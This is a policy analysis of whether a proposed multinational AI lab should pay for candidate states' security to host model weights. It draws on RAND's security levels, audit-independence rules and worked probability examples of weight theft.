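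Financial audit has the strictest rule. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm that audits an American listed company cannot also keep its books, design its financial systems or do several other kinds of work for it. The company's audit committee must approve most other services in advance. Congress passed the law after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing the company and about $27 million for other work. The international ethics code for accountants now also bars firms from providing a service to a listed audit client if they might then have to review their own work during the audit.

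The rule applies to the whole firm, so a firm cannot comply by assigning auditing and advising to different employees. But it can still advise companies it does not audit, and those companies may later become audit clients. The audited company also still pays the auditor. American law deals with this partly by making the company's audit committee, rather than its executives, responsible for hiring the auditor, and by having a separate board inspect audit firms.

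Such a ban in aviation would have forced the FAA to choose between helping Mexico and reassessing it. Mexico could have hired retired inspectors or asked ICAO for help, but it would have lost advisers who knew exactly how the FAA interprets the standards. A narrower rule would let the FAA do both but bar anyone who had advised Mexico from the reassessment team. That would stop inspectors from grading their own work, but their colleagues and managers might still want the FAA's assistance to look successful.

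## Should a joint AI lab fund its candidates' security?

Nobody has built a joint AI lab, so none has had to choose between helping a candidate and judging it. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, write that multinational development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, has no direct precedent. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used the label "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. They range from an institute that would test other people's models to a project that would build its own. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, thinks the biggest obstacle to the idea is the lack of a detailed plan.

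### Three proposals for a joint lab

Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers, data and computing power but cannot keep up with the United States or China alone. It would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, and states could take part at different levels, from founding member to research partner. A state could contribute people or data as well as money or computers. Abecassis and colleagues mention national security risks as a reason to vary the levels of participation, but their plan includes no security standard for sites and no aid for states that fall short.

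Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its proposal on the satellite organisation Intelsat. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other states could buy a share if they accepted the rules. Excluding a willing applicant would take a two-thirds majority, so a state with poor security might well get in. The draft treaty calls for AI models to be secure against theft, even by state-level cyberattack, but it sets no separate security test for applicants and does not mention aid. All the project's computers would be in founding members' territory, so a later member would have no site to secure.

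The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* does not mention paying for an applicant's security in its chapters on membership and funding. It proposes two tiers of membership. Full members would vote and have access to the sensitive work, while partial members would get only less sensitive research and products that run in the cloud. An existing member would act as each applicant's "champion", or main contact, before the members voted on its application. Members could later suspend or expel a state for a serious breach, such as passing on technology without permission. The funding chapter suggests that countries hosting computing centres might pay for their own infrastructure.

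This silence is not evidence of opposition to aid, since the founding members in these plans are mostly rich and many members would never host the most sensitive systems. But if hosts have to pay for their own security, poorer states will rarely become hosts.

### Five security levels for model weights

A trained model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The US research organisation RAND set out five levels of security for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The talk *Security* describes the lowest level as protection against amateurs.

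| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Guarded data centres, hardware security keys, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Tight limits on access, software that hinders copying, an elite outside team that tries to break in |
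| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A joint lab that made SL4 or SL5 its entry standard would therefore need to define its own test, because otherwise two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same building met the standard.

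Later work has built on these levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out, in a first draft, what a company would need to start building now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft comes from an independent task force, not from RAND. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels for protecting the methods used to improve AI systems.

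### Hosting weights, hosting chips or using a model remotely

A candidate's security needs depend mainly on what it will hold. RAND wrote its security levels for organisations with model weights to protect, so the last column is only a rough guide for the other two roles.

| Candidate's role | What it would need | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts weights | An isolated network, shielded rooms, vetted staff, secure chips, constant testing | SL4 or SL5 |
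| Hosts chips but no sensitive weights | A guarded data centre, stock checks, export controls, checks on who uses the chips | SL2 or SL3 |
| Uses models remotely | Secure accounts, checks on users, penalties for misuse | SL2 for the users' own systems |

For a site that holds model weights, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under their draft, each working copy of the weights stays inside a single facility with no connection to outside networks. The rooms would normally have no windows, and shielding would stop radio signals from escaping. Staff would enter through interlocking doors and never work there alone.

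Builders cannot add most of this to an ordinary data centre at short notice, so a candidate could not fix its site in the few months between applying and a vote. Even a rich host could not solve every problem by spending more. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's main processor to isolate a model in memory, and that the protection sold with commercial chips does not cover physical attacks.

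A state may vet staff better than a company can. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private firms can vet employees well enough without government help. A candidate state can use its own security service, but the other members then have to trust that service.

Chips that train or run the lab's model hold its weights while doing so, so a site that hosts them needs the highest security standard. Under the SL5 draft, even a data centre that never handles the weights must meet the standard if it is on the same secure network. The lighter requirements suit only a separate site for other work, such as cleaning data or training small models. The main danger there is that someone diverts the chips or secretly sells time on them, the kind of problem EXBS now works on in the Gulf.

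In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries by how far the United States would trust them with chips. The rule gave 18 allies and partners broad access and put most other countries, including Poland and the three Baltic states, in a more restricted tier. All four had graduated from EXBS by 2006. Pablo Chavez and Matthew Eitel, writing for the Washington policy institute CEPA, urged the Trump administration to move them up, or at least to work with them on the security baselines they would have to meet. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A joint lab would face the same complaint if it turned a candidate away before publishing its standard.

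### The size of the bill

The computers alone would cost far more than any of the older aid programmes. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading cluster of AI chips will rise from about $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, and that a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion. They warn that the methods behind these figures are uncertain. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that its lab would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

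Published prices for the security itself are much harder to find. If security added 1 per cent (an invented and probably low figure) to the cost of a leading cluster in 2028, securing one site would cost about $206 million, three and a half times EXBS's worldwide budget in 2016. A lab could probably afford to train a candidate's officials, but secure sites for even a few candidates would take up a major part of its budget.

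### The case for paying

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a weak site puts every member at risk. In a hypothetical lab, ten sites each hold a full copy, and each has a 2 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 18 per cent. If one site is badly protected and has a 20 per cent chance instead, the chance of at least one theft rises to 33 per cent. Aid that brought this site up to the standard of the others would nearly halve the risk to everyone.

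However, removing the weights from the weak site would reduce the risk slightly further, to 17 per cent, and cost much less. The argument therefore supports aid only where the lab has a good reason to put weights in that country, such as getting cheap electricity or preventing one powerful member from holding everything. Forethought proposes spreading data centres among the founding members, partly to prevent the United States from seizing control of the project.

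Forethought also suggests encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to consent to decrypting them. A thief who broke into one weak site would get a useless fragment. But the lab has to put the model back together somewhere to run it. Forethought proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible".

The other main argument for aid is that without it, poorer states could not become hosts and perhaps could not join at all. Excluding them would be unfair and could be dangerous. Forethought wants countries outside the project to benefit from it so that they have less reason to steal the weights or race to build their own AI. A government refused because it could not afford a secure building may turn to a rival project with lower standards.

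### The case against paying

A candidate that expects the lab to pay for its security may stop spending its own money on it. Suppose a government could secure its site this year for $50 million, or wait two years for the lab to cover $40 million of the cost. Its finance ministry would have a strong reason to wait. The delay might do the lab little harm while the site held nothing sensitive, but the lab would be paying for work the government could have afforded. The lab could remove the reason to wait by offering the same contribution to states that had already done the work, though this would cost more.

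Money already spent also creates pressure to admit the candidate. A shielded building with an isolated network has few other uses, and a director who has spent $200 million on one will find it hard to tell the members that the country failed. The lab could limit this pressure by paying in stages and testing the cheaper requirements, such as staff vetting, before funding construction.

Some of the skills would go to states that the lab later refused. RAND's 2026 report lists 44 ways AI know-how can leak, and according to the report, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of it. Trainers from the lab would have much of this know-how. A candidate that learned how the lab protected its own sites would also learn something about how to attack them. But until a state joined, the lab could teach from public standards, such as the SL5 draft and the US government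 controls it builds on. A refused state that had learned only how to protect its own computers would pose little threat.

Upkeep may be the most serious problem. The higher security levels require constant monitoring, repeated break-in tests and frequent repairs, and a site that could stop state hackers in 2027 may not stop them in 2030 if nobody improves it. Donors find it easier to pay for a building than for its guards. The radiation monitors that American agencies left at foreign borders show that equipment can stop working when a host lacks both the money and the desire to maintain it. If a member of a joint lab let its security lapse in this way, the other members would bear the risk.

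### Remote access without aid for secure sites

Most of these problems shrink if candidates never host the weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership between the United States and its allies in which all the computers would be on American soil, the US national security community would handle security, and allies would have limited access. Under Forethought's plan, even countries outside the project could pay to use some of its models over the internet, as long as they did not train large models without permission.

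Someone could still misuse remote access by stealing an official's account, using the model to plan an attack, or collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation. The lab itself can do much of the work to prevent this, for example by limiting how many questions each account can ask. The candidate would mainly have to check who its users are, protect their accounts and punish misuse. A project of about €1 million, the size of an early twinning project, might pay for much of the training this requires. RAND's levels don't cover misuse by people with legitimate access, so the lab would need another standard to judge this work.

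But remote access has its own security limits. In 2024 RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The lab might therefore keep its most dangerous models off the internet. The SL5 draft would let a distant office connect to the isolated network only if the office had shielded rooms and fully vetted staff. A candidate whose scientists wanted to work on the newest model from their own country would again need help, but to secure an office rather than a whole data centre.

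The political objection is harder to answer. Abecassis and colleagues want a joint lab largely because a state that buys AI from abroad can lose access to it. A member with only remote access would depend in the same way on the states hosting the computers. A treaty right to use the models and a vote on how the lab ran them would help, but neither could physically stop a host from cutting the connection. Forethought would give the leaders of all founding members a switch to shut down the data centres. That would let them stop a host from misusing the models but would not keep their own access open.

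Remote access suits a state that mainly wants to use advanced AI, but it is a poor offer to one that is joining to avoid depending on others.

### A numerical example

An invented example shows how aid and assessment interact. Of 100 candidates, 50 are ready to join, and aid raises that number to 70, which leaves 30 unready. An independent assessor passes 10 per cent of unready states by mistake, but an assessor that also gave the aid might be more lenient and pass 25 per cent. The table assumes that both assessors pass 90 per cent of the ready states.

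| Arrangement | Ready states admitted | Unready states admitted | Unready share of new members |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid, independent assessor | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Aid, helper also assesses | 63 | 7.5 | 10.6% |
| Aid, independent assessor | 63 | 3 | 4.5% |

The differences matter more if each new member holds a full copy of the weights. Suppose each unready member has a 10 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a year, and ready members have no such risk. The chance of at least one theft that year is then about 40 per cent without aid, 53 per cent with aid if the helper is also the assessor, and 26 per cent with aid and an independent assessor.

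By this measure the lab should pay for aid if it can find an independent assessor to judge the results, and otherwise pay for nothing. But this ranking depends on how strict the helper would be as an assessor and how well the aid works. The helper knows the site well, so it might be harder to fool than an outsider. If it passed fewer than one in six of the unready states, aid assessed by the helper would let in fewer of them than no aid would. If it passed fewer than one in ten, it would also let in fewer than the independent assessor. Very effective aid could also make assessment by the helper better than no aid, because with more than 80 ready states even a lenient helper would admit fewer than five unready ones.

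Aid could also make the independent assessor's job harder, because states that have had training know which documents to show and which answers to give. If this led the assessor to pass more than one in six unready states, instead of one in ten, aid would do more harm than good on this measure. The same would be true if the prospect of money attracted more than 20 extra candidates that remained unready.

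The assumption most likely to fail is that states will maintain their security. Aid makes 20 more states ready, and 18 of them get in. If more than two of those 18 later let their security lapse, the lab will have more unready members than if it had never given aid. In 2004, evaluators doubted that the results of 45 per cent of rated EU twinning projects would last. At that rate, about eight of the 18 would lapse, leaving the lab with 11 unready members, compared with five if it had given no aid. Those ratings were forecasts about a different kind of work, so the actual lapse rate could be much lower.

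Regular reassessment would reduce this problem. An assessor that caught 90 per cent of unready members would find about ten of the 11 in one round, if it was no more likely to miss states it had missed before. It would also wrongly fail five or six of the 55 members that were still ready, so the lab would need an appeals process.

A lab might reasonably care about something other than the number of unready members. Even with the lenient helper, aid brings in 18 more ready states along with 2.5 more unready ones. If members had only remote access, the benefit of the extra ready members could outweigh the harm from the extra unready ones.

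### Four ways to divide the work

The lab could fund and assess candidates itself, put the two jobs in separate units, hire an outside assessor, or leave the funding to its members.

| Design | Who appoints and pays the assessor | What the helper tells the assessor | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab funds and assesses | The lab's director | Everything | The lab defends its own spending |
| Separate units in the lab | The director, or a board above both units | Whatever the lab's rules allow | Pressure from above |
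| Lab funds, outsider assesses | The members' board | Agreed technical records | The outsider protects its contract |
| Members fund, lab assesses | The lab, from its general budget | Whatever the donor will share | Donors lobby for states they helped |

Combining the jobs is normal in computer security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends partnerships in which government agencies test AI companies' defences and help fix the weaknesses they find. This works well when both sides only want better security, but a candidate would also want to pass. The lab's staff would have some reason to be strict, because they would lose their work if a new member let the weights leak. This puts the lab closer to the FAA's position than to the World Bank's, and might keep it from being as lenient as the helper in the example.

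Separate units would still answer to the same director, and at the World Bank the pressure to change China's score came from above. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a Scaling and Deployment Board that would partly solve this problem. Its experts would be appointed by the members and would not take orders from the lab's director. However, the board would help write the lab's security rules and then audit how the lab applied them, so it would be more likely to notice a guard ignoring a rule than a flaw in the rule itself. If it also assessed candidates, it would judge them against the same rules.

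An outside assessor would be more independent, and a 2026 Illinois law gives some idea of how to hire one. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In July 2026 neither California nor New York required one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the audit's results, and the auditor must have demonstrated competence.

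A joint lab could copy all of these rules, but they still let the developer decide whether to rehire its auditor. The lab's members could instead appoint the assessor for one fixed, non-renewable term and pay it from a separate budget set in advance. Neither the candidate nor the lab's aid office should help choose the assessor.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists recommendations for improvement among the Illinois auditor's tasks. If the same auditor returns the next year, it may have to review the results of its own advice, which is a mild threat to its independence. A joint lab could avoid this by having its assessor say only which requirement a site had failed and letting the helper choose the remedy.

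Hiring an outside assessor creates a security risk, because the assessor would know the weak points of every site it visited. In Illinois, the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. A joint lab could go further and require the assessor to leave its notes at the site. The lab's members would also need to see more than the public will in Illinois, where the developer must publish only a high-level summary, within 30 days according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Members that could lose their weights through someone else's site should be able to send a vetted official to read the full report.

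Finding a competent outside assessor may be difficult. RAND wants the people who test an SL4 site to have experience dealing with intelligence agencies, and many people with that experience work or have worked for the government of a likely member. An assessor might therefore be independent of the lab but not of its most powerful member. A team from several countries would help, although the assessors might disagree about how much to show one another.

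If member states paid for the aid, the lab could assess sites it had not paid to secure. It would also have reason to assess them strictly, because its own weights would be at stake. But donors would probably choose candidates they already liked and then vote on their admission, much as EU governments do after sending twinning advisers. The "champion" in the Centre for Future Generations' plan could easily become this kind of donor. Donors might also use the work to gather intelligence, since an adviser who helps build a secure site learns how to get into it. Members could reduce individual donors' influence by paying into a common fund, but the lab would probably end up running the fund, which would make it both funder and assessor again.

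### What the helper may disclose and when aid should stop

If helping and assessing candidates are separate jobs, the helper needs a rule about what it may tell the assessor. As with the European Commission's advisers, telling the assessor everything would discourage candidates from being frank, and telling it nothing would waste what the helper had learned. A workable rule would let the helper share building plans, equipment lists and formal test results, but not what officials admit in advice sessions. The candidate should know the rule before the work begins. The helper would also need to report any break-in or disloyal employee that threatened the lab's existing systems.

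Confidentiality would hinder the assessor less on security than on export controls, because the assessor can test a site directly. It could put a worthless file the size of a real model on the candidate's servers and hire a team to steal it. RAND includes attempts to extract the weights among its SL4 measures. A successful theft would prove that the site was not ready, but a failed one would be weaker evidence that it was, because no test team has 1,000 experts and $1 billion.

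The lab should set an end date for aid before the aid begins, and should stop earlier if the candidate misses an agreed step, such as hiring and vetting its own guards. Otherwise each failed assessment becomes an argument for another year of funding. The host government should also commit its own money to upkeep before construction starts. If the site later fails a reassessment, the lab should remove the weights until the host has fixed the problems. This penalty is much easier to use than expulsion, because the country would remain a member and keep its remote access.

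The same approach could work for new members. The lab could pay for modest help with accounts, user checks and laws, then admit the state with remote access, and decide separately whether to put weights there. It would pay for an expensive site only in an existing member state that it had good reason to use as a host, and an outsider would assess the site before any weights arrived. Members would still feel some pressure to approve a site they had paid for, but rejecting it would no longer mean denying the country membership.
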